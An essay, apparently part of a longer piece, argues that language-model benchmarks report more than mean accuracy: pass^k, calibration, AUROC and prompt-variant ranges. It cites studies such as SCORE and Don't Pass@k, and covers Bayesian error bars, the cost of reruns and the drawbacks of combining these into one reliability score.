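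Zhou and colleagues emphasise one of the reversals, in which GPT-4.1 was ahead of GPT-4.1-mini on accuracy (59.6% to 58.4%) but behind on problems solved every time (47.5% to 50.0%). This is thin evidence, because the reversal depends on about three problems, given that 47.5% is impossible with 100 problems but fits 47 out of 99. With the other prompt, the two models had equal accuracy and GPT-4.1 led by two on problems solved every time.

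Accuracy doesn't show how many tasks a user has to worry about. With the longer prompt, o4-mini failed 13.8% of its attempts, but it failed at least once on 25% of the problems. A company should plan for the 25% figure, which it can't get from a ranking, even a correct one.

The defence is also much stronger for consistency than for confidence. The most accurate agent on the Princeton dashboard had one of the lowest AUROCs, so someone who needs a model that can identify its own mistakes can't find one by sorting by accuracy.

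### What a fuller report would contain

Five entries would restore most of what matters:

| Entry | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over several runs, with its standard error | Whether a lead is larger than the noise |
| pass^k, with pass@k beside it | How many tasks the model solves every time, and how many more it can solve with retries |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, for each subject | Where the model is overconfident and where it is underconfident |
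| AUROC | Whether low confidence helps to find the mistakes |
| Lowest, mean and highest accuracy across prompt variants | How much the result depends on wording |

Some benchmarks already publish parts of this. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports pass@3 and pass^3 side by side, and Claude Opus 5 has the highest pass^3, at 78.8%. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning on patients' records, reports mean accuracy over runs, its standard deviation, pass@k and pass^k. It also reports the share of cases in which every attempt reached the same verdict, right or wrong, which helps readers distinguish a model whose verdicts vary between attempts from one that makes the same mistake every time.

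*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tests a model on each question with ten different prompts, then with the answer options in different orders, and finally with five random seeds. It reports the mean, lowest and highest accuracy, along with a consistency rate, which is the share of pairs of responses to the same question that agree.

Llama 3.1 405B and the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B scored 70.5% and 69.5% on MMLU-Pro with one order of answer options, and 75% and 63% with another. An evaluator who tried only one of these orders could have reported a lead of either one point or 12. Both models date from 2024, and this test of answer order puts all the right answers in the same position, so a model that favours a particular letter gains or loses more than it would on an ordinary exam.

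*SCORE* also shows why consistency should be read alongside accuracy. When only the random seed changed, Qwen2-7B had the highest consistency rate on MMLU-Pro, 92.5%, even though it was the smallest model tested and had low accuracy. The rate for Llama 3.1 405B was 83.3%.

### Error bars from a Bayesian estimate

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, offer another way to fill in the first entry. They start by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each item, then update this belief with the results. If a model succeeds on s of N attempts, the estimated success rate is

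$$\frac{s+1}{N+2}$$

Five successes in five attempts give an estimate of 6/7, or 0.86, and no successes give 1/7, or 0.14. The estimate also comes with an interval whose width stays above zero even when all five attempts agree, whereas an ordinary calculation of rerun noise would give zero.

The method's average score over all items is (Na + 1)/(N + 2), where a is ordinary accuracy. This score rises with a, so the method ranks models in the same order as accuracy does. Hariri and colleagues found that it reached the final ranking with far fewer attempts than pass@k, whose estimates are noisier. That supports ranking models by average accuracy, but it isn't a reason to drop pass@k or pass^k when users care about retries or repeated success.

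With five attempts per question, the Bayesian method turns an accuracy of 98% into 84%, because it initially assumes that middling success rates are as common as extreme ones. In Wang's data, success rates cluster near 0 and 1. Hariri and colleagues give a conversion between the two scales, so an evaluator can publish the ordinary accuracy with the Bayesian error bar. That error bar covers only the variation between reruns of the same questions.

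They also recommend not declaring a winner while two models' intervals overlap. This rule is cautious because, if both scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores differ by 3.9 standard errors, while a difference of 2.8 is already statistically significant.

### What it would cost

*SCORE* can require 24 responses to each question, from nine prompts (the researchers excluded one that distorted the results), ten orders of the options and five seeds. A developer could fill in the five entries with just nine passes through the benchmark, five with the main prompt and one with each of four variants. Asking for the model's confidence adds only a short question, which should come after the answer to avoid influencing it.

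Nine passes are practical for a multiple-choice exam but much less so for agents that work for hours on each task. Hariri and colleagues suggest adding attempts only until the intervals are narrow enough for the decision being made. Andrikopoulos recommends running a small set of tasks every few months.

Some of this information requires no further testing. An evaluator who has already averaged five runs can calculate pass^5 from the same grades. Publishing the grade and confidence for every response lets others calculate calibration by subject.

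### Why not combine them into a reliability score?

Merging the five entries into one score makes models easier to rank, but it can hide a low value in one entry. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* proposes G-Pass@k, a metric that reflects both a model's potential and its stability over many attempts. In the Princeton team's overall reliability score, an agent with 0.9 for consistency, 0.6 for predictability and 0.9 for robustness gets the same 0.8 as an agent with 0.8 on all three, although the first agent's confidence is much less useful.

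Different measures of consistency can also rank agents differently. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran four coding agents repeatedly on the same tasks. Claude was the steadiest in the number of steps it took, which varied by 17.7% relative to its average, compared with 44.9% for Gemini. But Gemini's finished code was more alike from run to run, with a similarity of 0.42 against Claude's 0.13, though part of that similarity came from a fault in which Gemini got stuck repeating the same commands. Combining these measures into a single consistency score would require choosing how much weight to give each.

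*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps the measures separate and recommends setting a minimum for each before testing begins, so that an agent that often breaks the rules can't make up for it by being consistent. The minimums depend on the job. A coding assistant whose work goes through automatic tests can be useful even with a low pass^5, but an agent that sends payments needs a high one. Its confidence also needs to be low enough when it makes a mistake that someone will step in and stop the payment.
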